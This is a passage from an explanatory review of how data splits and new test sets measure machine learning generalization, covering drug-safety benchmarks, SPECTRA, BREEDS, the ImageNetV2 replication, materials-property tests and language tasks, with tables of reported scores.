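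The control uses the same groups and proportions but assigns them by an ordinary scaffold split, so any extra error comes from the choice of test groups. Zheng and colleagues compared the two splits on six tasks that matter for drug safety and dosing. They also tried Lo-Hi and DataSAIL, two published methods for making low-similarity splits. The scores are for a small neural network.

| Task | Measure | Scaffold control | Frontier | Lo-Hi | DataSAIL |
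|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into the brain | AUROC | 0.879 | 0.409 | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| Absorption in the gut | AUROC | 0.717 | 0.538 | 0.691 | 0.412 |
| Liver injury | AUROC | 0.811 | 0.584 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inhibition of the enzyme CYP2D6 | AUPRC | 0.569 | 0.383 | 0.262 | – |
| Binding to blood proteins | Average error | 11.2 | 17.9 | – | 10.4 |
| Solubility | Average error | 1.37 | 1.92 | 1.54 | – |

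AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is a related measure for tasks with few positives. Higher is better for both. The dashes mark splits that the software either couldn't produce or couldn't finish in the time allowed.

The frontier gave worse results than the control on every task. Zheng and colleagues report that it raised the error by a median of 87% and a mean of 130%. The average scores in the table give a median of 61% and a mean of 119%, with error taken as 1 minus the score for the first four tasks. The larger figures probably come from calculating the increase for each run separately and then averaging, which gives a lot of weight to runs where the control did very well. Both means depend heavily on the brain task.

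On that task, the network did worse than guessing. From the least to the most remote fifth of the test molecules, the share that enter the brain fell from 65% to 14%, while the network's average predicted probability of entry rose from 0.71 to 0.91. A larger network that takes the molecule's structure directly as input scored 0.659 on the same split, so the worse-than-guessing result was a failure of the small network. The larger network still did worse on the frontier than on the control in all four tasks where Zheng and colleagues tried it. For liver injury, the difference was small (0.733 on the frontier and 0.765 on the control) and came from a single run.

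Although the procedure ignores the labels, it changed how common each label is. In one of the runs, 86% of the training molecules enter the brain, compared with 48% of the test molecules. Züfle and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the mix of labels, but doing so may have pushed their test sets towards the boundary between labels.

No method gives the hardest split for every task, as the other columns show. DataSAIL's split was harder than the frontier for gut absorption but slightly easier than the control for protein binding. One reason is that the methods measure distance differently, and the distance depends on how the molecules are described. When Zheng and colleagues ranked the frontier molecules by novelty under four descriptions, including fingerprints and physical properties, the rankings' average correlation was only 0.32.

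### Series of splits

A single split gives a model's score at a single distance from the training data. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, measured how the score changes as the distance grows. Their method, SPECTRA, is for genetic and protein data and works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a property that should affect how well a model generalizes, and a rule for when two samples share it. In a collection of variants of one gene, two samples might count as similar if they have at least one mutation in common. In a collection of different proteins, they count as similar if more than 30% of their aligned positions match.
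2. They draw a graph in which every sample is a point and a line connects each similar pair.
3. They choose a parameter between 0 and 1 and go through the samples in random order. They keep the first sample and delete each of its neighbours with a probability equal to the parameter, then do the same with the next remaining sample, and so on.
4. They split the samples they kept at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

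When Ektefaie and colleagues set the parameter to 0, they delete no samples and get an ordinary random split. At 1, no two remaining samples are similar, so the cross-split overlap (the share of test samples with a similar sample in training) is zero. They increase the parameter in steps of 0.05 and make three splits at each step. They train and test a new model on each of the 63 splits, plot the scores against the parameter, and summarize the results by the area under the curve. They plot the parameter rather than the overlap because the range of overlap differs between datasets.

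The deletions also shrink the dataset. Suppose five samples form a chain, A–B–C–D–E, where only neighbours are similar. With the parameter at 1, starting from C deletes B and D and leaves three samples, while starting from B leaves only two. A lower score at a high setting can therefore be partly due to a smaller training set.

An invented example shows what the curve adds. The table gives the accuracy of three models at five settings.

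| Parameter | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 89% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 76.25% |
| Model B | 84% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Model C | 94% | 92% | 88% | 70% | 46% | 80% |

Models A and B tie on a split made at 0.5, so testing only there would miss that A is 8 points better on a random split and B is 26 points better when there is no overlap. The area differs between A and B, but it is the same for B and C, even though C is 30 points worse at the far end. Because the area averages over all the settings, it can hide a large drop at one of them.

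Ektefaie and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from a tuberculosis bacterium's genes whether it resists the antibiotic rifampicin. The model's AUROC fell from above 0.9 on a random split to 0.5 at zero overlap, but the area under its curve of AUROC against overlap was still 0.86. The drop was inevitable because the model's only inputs are the mutations found in the training samples, and a test sample at zero overlap has none of them. Two neural networks, including a large protein model called ESM2, stayed above 0.7 at zero overlap, so they had learned something that carries over to new mutations.

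All the models that Ektefaie and colleagues ran through the full series got worse as the overlap between the training and test data fell, and none was best at everything. They fine-tuned ESM2 to predict how brightly variants of a jellyfish protein glow. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured values was above 0.9 at high overlap and below 0.4 at low overlap.

They also measured the overlap between training and test data in existing benchmark splits. In a test of recognising distantly related proteins, the standard "family" split, where the test proteins belong to families that also occur in training, had an overlap of 97%, about the same as SPECTRA gives at 0.025. In the "superfamily" split, the test proteins come from new families, but training still includes other families from the same broader groups. This split had an overlap of 71%, and two networks were 50% less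 accurate on it than on the family split. For a dataset of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, a split by date had an overlap of 76%.

The curve's usefulness depends on how well the chosen property captures the differences that affect performance. One network's scores for rifampicin resistance varied between splits with the same parameter, by up to 31% at a setting of 0.95. Most resistance comes from mutations in one short stretch of a gene, and the network did worse when the training and test mutations were in different parts of that stretch. The property used here, whether two samples share a mutation, doesn't capture that difference in location. Producing a curve can also be slow, taking from an hour for logistic regression to five days for the fine-tuned ESM2.

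### Swapping classes of photographs

Milbich and colleagues make their series of photograph splits by moving whole classes, such as a species of bird or a model of car, between the training and test sets. The task is to find pictures of the same kind of object, including kinds that the model has never seen. Starting from the standard split, they find the training class that is much closer to the average test photograph than to the average training photograph, and the test class for which the reverse is true. They swap the two and repeat until swapping no longer increases the Fréchet distance between the sets. To increase the distance further, they delete the classes closest to the other set, keeping at least half of the data.

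Unlike SPECTRA, this method keeps the amount of data constant during the swaps, though not during the deletions. Milbich and colleagues choose the swaps by comparing only averages, so the method guarantees nothing about individual pictures, and a few test classes may still look very much like a training class.

Every method was tested on eight or nine splits of each of three datasets, and performed steadily worse as the distance between the training and test data grew. On the bird and car datasets, the ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same, but the gaps between them widened. On a large collection of product photographs, two established methods, ArcFace and ProxyAnchor, fell behind the others on the more distant splits, so their results on the standard split gave too favourable a picture. Larger networks scored somewhat better overall, but their performance fell just as much with distance.

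Milbich and colleagues then let the models adapt to the new classes using two or five pictures of each. The adaptation helped more on the distant splits, as expected if the models lacked information about the new classes.

### New kinds of dog

Distances between activations are hard to interpret, because it is hard to tell what a Fréchet distance of 100 looks like. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) instead defines the difference between training and test data in words. It groups the classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into broader classes. The model learns to recognise each broad class from some of its subclasses and is tested on others. In one task, it learns the class "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears, then is tested on polar bears and brown bears.

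ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy based on word meaning, but classes with related meanings don't always look alike. Umbrellas and roofs, for instance, are both "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand according to appearance. They made four tasks, each with 13 to 30 broad classes, and randomly divided the 4 to 20 subclasses in each broad class between the training and test sets.

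In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30% on the new subclasses. Models that were more accurate on the familiar subclasses also kept a larger share of their accuracy on the new ones. Retraining only the last layer on the new subclasses recovered part of the loss, so the earlier layers had already learned some useful features. Training methods for protecting models against noise and other distortions helped by a few percentage points at most.

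Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether the new subclasses were simply harder to recognise. They showed people example pictures from two broad classes without naming the classes, then asked them to sort new pictures into the two groups. People did only slightly worse with new subclasses than with familiar ones, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. The best model did better than people on familiar subclasses but worse on new ones. This is good evidence that the models' accuracy falls because the new subclasses are unfamiliar. It isn't conclusive, because people had already seen animals such as polar bears before the test, even though they weren't told the class names.

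Researchers can also use the hierarchy to get some control over the size of the shift. Testing on subclasses close to the training ones makes the shift smaller, and testing on distant ones makes it larger. But the scores on the four tasks don't form a curve like SPECTRA's, because the tasks also differ in the number of classes and the amount of training data.

### Robust at one distance, fragile at the next

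Real models can perform equally well at one distance and differ at another, like models A and B in the invented example. In *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) predicted the future laboratory results of intensive care patients using a network called xLSTM and a version with an extra component for learning how measurements change over time. On a random split of patients, the two did about equally well at predicting results further in the future. On splits where the training and test patients were less and less similar, the version with the extra component did better. On one of the two hospital datasets, its performance stayed stable while the plain network's got significantly worse.

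Test sets can be built by increasing the shift in small steps. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of random noise to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained models on clean pictures and on level 1, the mildest noise. For each training method, they took the three models out of 20 that did best at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6.

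| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD, Mixup and spectral decoupling are training methods that might make models more robust. In the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. In ResNet-50, a much larger network, ordinary training and spectral decoupling were almost equal at level 4 but about 22 points apart at level 6. The 22-point gap is less certain, because the three models with ordinary training differed widely from one another at level 6.

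Choosing the best models at level 4 slightly inflates their scores there, but that can't explain drops of 20 to 40 points. Images of what the networks respond to suggest a better explanation. The ordinarily trained model relied on small local details, which are reliable in clean pictures but disappear in heavy noise. The best CAD model relied more on the digit's overall shape. Both kinds of model do well until the noise is strong enough to destroy the details.

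Testing only at the largest shift is also unreliable. In further experiments, training on strongly altered pictures sometimes made models robust to every milder version of the same change, but in other cases it helped little or lowered accuracy on them.

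## Is a harder test set the same thing as a more different one?

A harder test set is not necessarily more different from the training data, although both kinds of split usually lower accuracy. Some test sets are harder but contain little that is new, while others are different by design but hardly harder at all. A drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the data has shifted, and a large distance between datasets is not enough to predict a drop.

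### New pictures from the old source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) remade the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they took new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection it came from, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the ones that matched each class. The new test sets are CIFAR-10.1, with about 2,000 pictures, and ImageNetV2, with 10,000.

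Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, more than the sampling error of about 1 point. These drops don't seem to be caused by researchers gradually fitting their systems to a standard test set, the problem Gorman and Bedrick suspected. That would have made newer models lose more accuracy than older ones, but they lost less.

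The new pictures don't look different. *OoD-Bench* (2022), a comparison of datasets, places ImageNetV2 among those where the difference between training and test pictures is hard to see. Recht and colleagues, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), added 1,010 of the new CIFAR-10 pictures to the training set and tested a network on the other 1,011. It scored 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials, compared with 84.9% without the extra pictures. They argue that the extra pictures would have helped more if the new data were very different. This is weak evidence, because the additions made up only 2% of the training set and the sampling error on 1,011 pictures is about 2 points in either direction.

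A statistical test in *AutoSciDACT* (2025) detected a clear shift between 8,500 of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures and 1,500 from CIFAR-10.1, after a network trained on CIFAR-10 had reduced each picture to four numbers. With samples this large, however, a test can detect even a small shift. The test may also be detecting difficulty. If the network puts pictures of the same class close together, hard pictures will tend to fall between the classes, so a set with more of them will have a different distribution even if it shows no new kinds of object.

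Lu, Nott and colleagues made a second remake, CIFAR-10.2, for their paper *Harder or Different?* (2020). According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), they also followed the original procedure and drew on Tiny Images, but used different annotators. *Deephys* (2023) reports accuracy about 10 points lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. It analysed what individual neurons respond to and found little novelty in CIFAR-10.2, but many more mislabelled and difficult pictures.

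### One scale of difficulty

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of these drops, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. It is a close relative of the Rasch model. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

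accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to a classifier's accuracy on two test sets gives a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1), where the subscript 1 refers to the old test set and 2 to the new one. If difficulty varies equally within both sets, u is 1, and every classifier moves down this scale by the same amount. The CIFAR-10 results fit a uniform shift very well. The last column of the table shows the accuracies given by a shift of 0.45, a value chosen to fit the data.

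| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.1, from a shift of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The best classifier loses 2.9 points and the worst loses 12.5, but both losses correspond to the same increase in difficulty. The better classifiers lose fewer points because most pictures are easy enough for them that a slight increase in difficulty doesn't cause errors. For eight ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 35% to 83%, the shift is between 0.31 and 0.36.

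The scores are therefore consistent with all the new pictures being a little harder. But they might also be consistent with the new pictures being unfamiliar. All the classifiers for a dataset were trained on much the same pictures, so anything missing from the training set would be unfamiliar to all of them.

### How often people pick a picture

The Mechanical Turk workers' selections provide more direct evidence about difficulty. The workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that belonged to a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed wrong labels by hand.

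| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The three sets have the same source and classes, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. The easiest set also differs from the original test set, but models do better on it.

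The drop on the matched set is puzzling because the original test set had almost the same selection frequency, 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its selection frequency was a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select it.

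They explain the flaw with coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but about half of their next ten flips will land tails.

The Flickr pool is like the pile of fair coins, because it contains many poor examples, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered the original pictures. A Flickr picture with seven votes out of ten is therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with seven votes. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case, in which the true selection frequencies follow the distribution Beta(α, β) in the pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in the original test set. (Beta distributions are a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1.) Matching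 on n votes then produces a mixture:

new test set = n / (n + α + β) × original + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × pool

With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the new set's average selection frequency is 57%. This is a weighted average of the original set's 60% and the unfiltered pool's 50%, with weights of 71% and 29%. More votes reduce the error, but no finite number removes it.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture without being able to tell which set it came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than before, probably because only workers with a good record were admitted. After reweighting ImageNetV2 to have the same true selection frequencies as the original, Engstrom and colleagues estimated an accuracy drop of 3.6 points (±1.5) instead of 11.7. The flawed matching thus accounts for 8.1 points,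 or about 70% of the drop.

The exact share depends on the statistical method. The remaining drop is 5.7 points using the 40 workers' votes without correction, 4.6 with the jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, and 3.6 with an explicit model of how the votes arise. But all three are less than half the original drop. The bias also appears in the data that Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

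The other 3.6 points could come from a real shift, from fitting to the old test set or from further bias. For example, two groups of workers, several years apart, had accepted the original pictures, while only the later group had accepted the new ones. Most of the drop, however, comes from pictures that are less clear examples of their classes. This is formally a distribution shift, but it doesn't require pictures of new subjects or from a new source.

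The new pictures might still be harder for models than for people. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues) compared models from 2020 and earlier with five trained people. On the 590 object classes, the people were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model on ImageNet and 11 points more accurate on ImageNetV2.

A uniform increase in difficulty can widen a person's lead over a model, so a wider lead on ImageNetV2 does not by itself show that something in it is unfamiliar to the models. For example, a person might score 94% and a model 90%. Under the Rasch model, if every picture then becomes one unit harder for both, their scores fall to 85% and 77%, and the person's lead grows from 4 to 8 points.

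### The confusion score

Selection frequency reflects difficulty for people. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured difficulty for models instead, without using any labels. They trained M networks with different random starting points. After each epoch t (one pass through the training data), they averaged the probabilities that the networks gave to each class for a picture x:

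p_t(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ f_t⁽ⁱ⁾(x)

Here f_t⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the list of probabilities from network i. The confusion score is the entropy of these averages, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread, averaged over all T epochs:

s(x) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_j −p_tʲ(x) log p_tʲ(x)

The index j runs over the classes. The entropy is 0 if all the networks give the same class a probability of 1, and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if the average is spread evenly over ten classes. It is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if half the networks give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, but also if every network gives each of the two a probability of 0.5.

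| Test set | Average confusion score | Accuracy after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds pictures from ImageNet. On all three alternative test sets, most of the drop in accuracy came from pictures with high confusion scores.

Şimşek and colleagues used the score to predict accuracy on the new sets. They divided the pictures into 40 groups by score, measured accuracy in each group on CIFAR-10, then weighted these accuracies by each group's share of the new set. Suppose there are only two groups, and a model gets 95% of the clear pictures and 60% of the confusing ones right. If the share of confusing pictures rises from 20% to 40%, the model's predicted accuracy falls from 88% to 81%.

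The predictions were best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, which has the most label errors. The confusion score can't reflect label errors, because a picture labelled "truck" gets a low score when all the networks confidently classify it as a car. Label errors may also explain why accuracy is lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1, even though CIFAR-10.2 has a slightly lower average confusion score.

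The confusion score depends on the training data, so it can't show whether CIFAR-10.1 is harder or more different. Suppose a clear photograph shows a type of aircraft that is missing from the training set. The networks may disagree about it, which would give the photograph a high score. Adding similar aircraft to the training set would probably lower the score, even though the photograph hasn't changed. A badly blurred aircraft might keep a high score no matter what the networks were trained on.

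The high-scoring pictures seem to include both difficult and unfamiliar ones. Some lack the usual features of their class, such as wings, and others have unusual colours or backgrounds. The rise from 0.357 to 0.550 therefore mixes difficulty with unfamiliarity in unknown proportions. Şimşek and colleagues consider it essential that the score depends on both the data and the model. That makes sense for finding the pictures that a particular model will get wrong, but it means the score can't measure difficulty alone.

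### Materials with a missing element

Materials science researchers often test whether a model can predict the properties of new kinds of material by holding out a whole category from the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 such tests on three databases, the largest with about a million materials. The models predicted formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a material forms from its elements. In one test, models trained only on materials without magnesium had to predict the formation energies of materials with magnesium. Other tests held out a group of elements or a type of crystal symmetry.

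Li and colleagues measured performance with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values in the test set. A perfect model has an R² of 1. A model that always predicts ȳ has an R² of 0, and a worse model has a negative R².

On the Materials Project database, a neural network called ALIGNN kept an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that held out one element. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines decision trees, did so in 68%. Holding out one of the standard symmetry classes, called space groups, mattered even less, and ALIGNN stayed above 0.95 in every such test.

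ALIGNN's R² on a random split of the same database was 0.996, which leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5% unexplained, more than twelve times as much. So these results show that the predictions stayed good, but they don't show that the tests were as easy as a random split.

The clearest example of a test set that was different but not harder consisted of all materials with five or more elements, which were excluded from training. ALIGNN's average error on these materials was lower than on ordinary test data. Other researchers had presented success on this test as an emergent ability of deep learning models.

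To explain the good results, Li and colleagues checked whether the test materials lay near training materials in the model's representation. They reduced each representation to two numbers with UMAP and counted a test material as covered if the density of training materials around it was above a threshold.

| Materials held out | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|
| With any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
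| With five or more elements | 92% |
| With magnesium | 76% |
| With oxygen | 13% |
| With hydrogen | 13% |

Within a single test set, predictions were also better for covered materials. Among the oxygen materials, ALIGNN's R² was above 0.9 for those that were covered and close to 0 for the rest.

Removing an element always changes the distribution of the training data, but it doesn't always make the test materials unfamiliar. As with the odd and even numbers, the size of the shift depends on the representation. ALIGNN describes an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so it can treat magnesium much like the elements around it. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a written description of each material, has no such built-in information and handles each element as a separate word. It did well on random splits but was the worst model in most of the tests with a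 missing element.

Li and colleagues measured coverage in a representation that ALIGNN learned, which may place the materials ALIGNN predicts accurately near its training data. Coverage would then partly restate accuracy. The figure for the fifth row partly answers this objection, because it comes from the fixed list of properties that XGBoost uses as input. Even there, coverage only roughly predicted the error on an individual material.

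### When more data makes predictions worse

The models did badly on materials with hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, and R² was sometimes negative for hydrogen and fluorine. The errors were partly systematic, since ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen materials overall. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so they could help to rank materials.

More training data sometimes made the problem worse. When Li and colleagues enlarged the training set from 100 materials to 100,000, ALIGNN's error on fluorine materials rose, although its error on ordinary test data fell. On the largest database, its error on hydrogen materials grew fivefold as the training set went from 10,000 to a million. Training for longer had a similar effect on XGBoost, whose error on fluorine materials fell during the first 20 rounds and then kept rising.

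For materials with five or more elements, by contrast, more data steadily reduced the error. A developer who tested only on these materials would conclude that a larger training set helps with new kinds of material. Li and colleagues think the models fit the training materials too closely in the hard cases, but don't know the root cause.

### Held-out clusters that were easier

In *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) tried to create a distribution shift by holding out clusters. They divided each of several materials datasets into ten clusters by chemical composition, then trained a neural network called Roost on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every cluster and averaging the results. Roost often did better on the held-out clusters than on ordinary test data.

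They conclude that a difference in the inputs doesn't guarantee a difference in the outputs. They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Every cluster was the test set once, so an unusually easy choice of cluster can't explain the result, but small, easy clusters may have had too much influence on the average.

Fu and colleagues then replaced the clusters with other splits, one of which held out the materials with the highest values of the property Roost had to predict. For perovskites, a family of crystals, the average error rose from about 0.06 to between 1.1 and 1.2. This split is hard because the correct answers lie outside the training range, whether or not the materials themselves resemble those in the training set.

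Another split held out all materials with calcium. The table shows Roost's average error on perovskites with three ways of describing the elements.

| Description of each element | Ordinary test data | Materials with calcium |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary code | 0.088 | 0.254 |
| Nine physical properties | 0.084 | 0.130 |
| Numbers learned by another network, MEGNet | 0.081 | 0.088 |

The same split almost tripled the error with one description and barely changed it with another. The comparison slightly favors MEGNet, because its numbers come from training on about 69,000 materials, which probably included many with calcium. But the nine physical properties don't come from such training, and using them also removed most of the increase in error.

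### Different texts, same accuracy

Larson and Shah's software library lets researchers compare many splits on the same data. In their experiments, they used a fixed language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on 70% of the texts. They split each class separately to keep the mix of labels the same. The five datasets contain questions (TREC), sentences from film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News), requests to a digital assistant (CLINC-150) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). The table shows the accuracy on a random split, averaged over the classes, and the points lost on six splits that don't use the labels to choose examples within a class.

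| Split | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (accuracy) | 87.2% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Texts farthest from the average | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Minimum cut | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Texts in sparse regions | 20.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outliers | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
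| Largest MMD found | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

The minimum cut joins similar texts into a network and divides it where the links are weakest. On TREC it produced the largest drop in accuracy of all, but on SST-2 it had no effect, even though a classifier could distinguish the training sentences from the test sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995 (1 is perfect).

The training and test sentences differed mainly in length, averaging 7.2 and 15.3 words respectively, but the review classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences. The effect of length depends on the task, however. On SPIDER, Godbole and Jia's length split lowered T5-base's score by almost 29 points.

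The split designed to produce the largest maximum mean discrepancy also lowered scores only a little, by at most 5 points on any of the five datasets. On two of them, the drop was no larger than the half-point variation between random splits. Maximizing a distance measure is therefore not a reliable way to make a test hard.

The large drops in the table don't show that unfamiliarity caused them either. Texts far from the average are unusual, so they may be hard for any model. When Larson and Shah did the reverse with RVL-CDIP and tested on the most typical pages, the accuracy of two fine-tuned networks rose by 2.1 and 4.1 points.

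### Inferences from a drop and from a distance

The ImageNetV2 results show that a drop in accuracy doesn't imply unfamiliar content. A slight change in how clearly the pictures show their subjects can lower a model's accuracy by many points, as the hard test did in the four-group example. The SST-2 results show that even an almost perfect separation between training and test data doesn't imply a drop. In the materials tests, a good score on a category missing from the training set doesn't show that a model can extrapolate, unless the test examples are also far from the training data in a representation that matters for the task.

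Difference still matters. In the table of text splits, 28 of the 30 results are drops, so it is reasonable to expect lower scores when data look different. The drop on ImageNetV2 is real, whatever its cause, and anyone who collects pictures in the same way should expect similar scores. Comparisons between models are safer than the absolute scores, since the models ranked nearly the same on the new pictures as on the old ones.

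Several kinds of evidence together can also make a convincing case that a model failed because the data were unfamiliar. Most of the hydrogen materials lay outside the region that the training data covered, and the error on them grew as the models trained on more data from other materials. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for this, because extra training data might not help with hard materials, but it should not make the predictions five times worse.

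## Which splits best predict performance on newly collected data?

A split predicts performance well if the score on its test set is close to the score on test data collected separately from the training dataset. Researchers have compared these two scores for some tasks, mainly in language processing and drug discovery. In these comparisons, random splits usually overestimate performance on the new data, but no other split predicts it reliably. How well each split predicts performance depends on how the new data differ from the old.

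### Seven language tasks

Søgaard and colleagues used seven tasks to test their argument against random splits. Five are part-of-speech tagging, writing headlines, estimating the quality of machine translations, predicting the emoji in a tweet and sorting news headlines by subject. The other two are probing tasks, which test what a language model's representation of a sentence contains. One tests whether the representation reveals a particular word, and the other whether it reveals that two neighbouring words are in the wrong order.

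Each task had random splits, a length split that tests on roughly the longest 10% of sentences, and Wasserstein splits, which hold out the neighbourhood of a randomly chosen example. Each task also had a new sample for comparison. The tagger was trained on the Wall Street Journal, and its new sample came from the news agency Xinhua. For the probing tasks, the new sample came from a different collection of books. For the headline, emoji and news subject tasks, it was the most recent part of the dataset, which was kept out of all the splits.

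Most of the scores are error reductions:

r = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the model's score and b is the score of a baseline, usually random guessing. If guessing gets 50% right and the model gets 90% right, r is 0.8. The baseline for headlines copies the article's first sentence. The translation scores are average errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Random split | Length split | Wasserstein split | New sample |
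|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word in sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News subjects | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random splits overestimated performance on newly collected data for all seven tasks. The length splits still overestimated it for five, even though every test sentence was longer than any training sentence. The Wasserstein splits overestimated it for four. For the emoji and news subject tasks, the length split was easier than a random one, perhaps because a longer text gives the model more clues.

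Søgaard and colleagues summarize the results by the mean squared difference between each split's scores and the scores on the new samples. They report 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for Wasserstein splits. The scores in the table give 0.031, 0.015 and 0.013, which rank the splits in the same order. More than half of each total comes from the swapped-words task, where every split gave scores far higher than those on the new samples. Without that task, the values are 0.015, 0.008 and 0.004, so the ranking doesn't depend on that task.

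The evidence that Wasserstein splits predict better than length splits is weaker than the evidence that both predict better than random splits. Wasserstein splits come out ahead of length splits only when the translation task is included, and its scores are in different units from the rest. Without translation, length and Wasserstein splits both have an average error of 0.014, compared with 0.033 for random splits. A small average error can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. On the emoji task, the model scored worse than guessing on the Wasserstein split but slightly better than guessing on the new tweets, and the random split gave the closest estimate of the three.

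### Were the new samples from the same domain?

Søgaard and colleagues describe all the new samples as in-domain, meaning that they come from similar sources and that any user would expect a decent model to handle them. If so, the drops in performance show that random splits overestimate how well models do even in ordinary use. If the new samples differ more from the original data than this description implies, the drops show only that models do worse on text unlike their training data.

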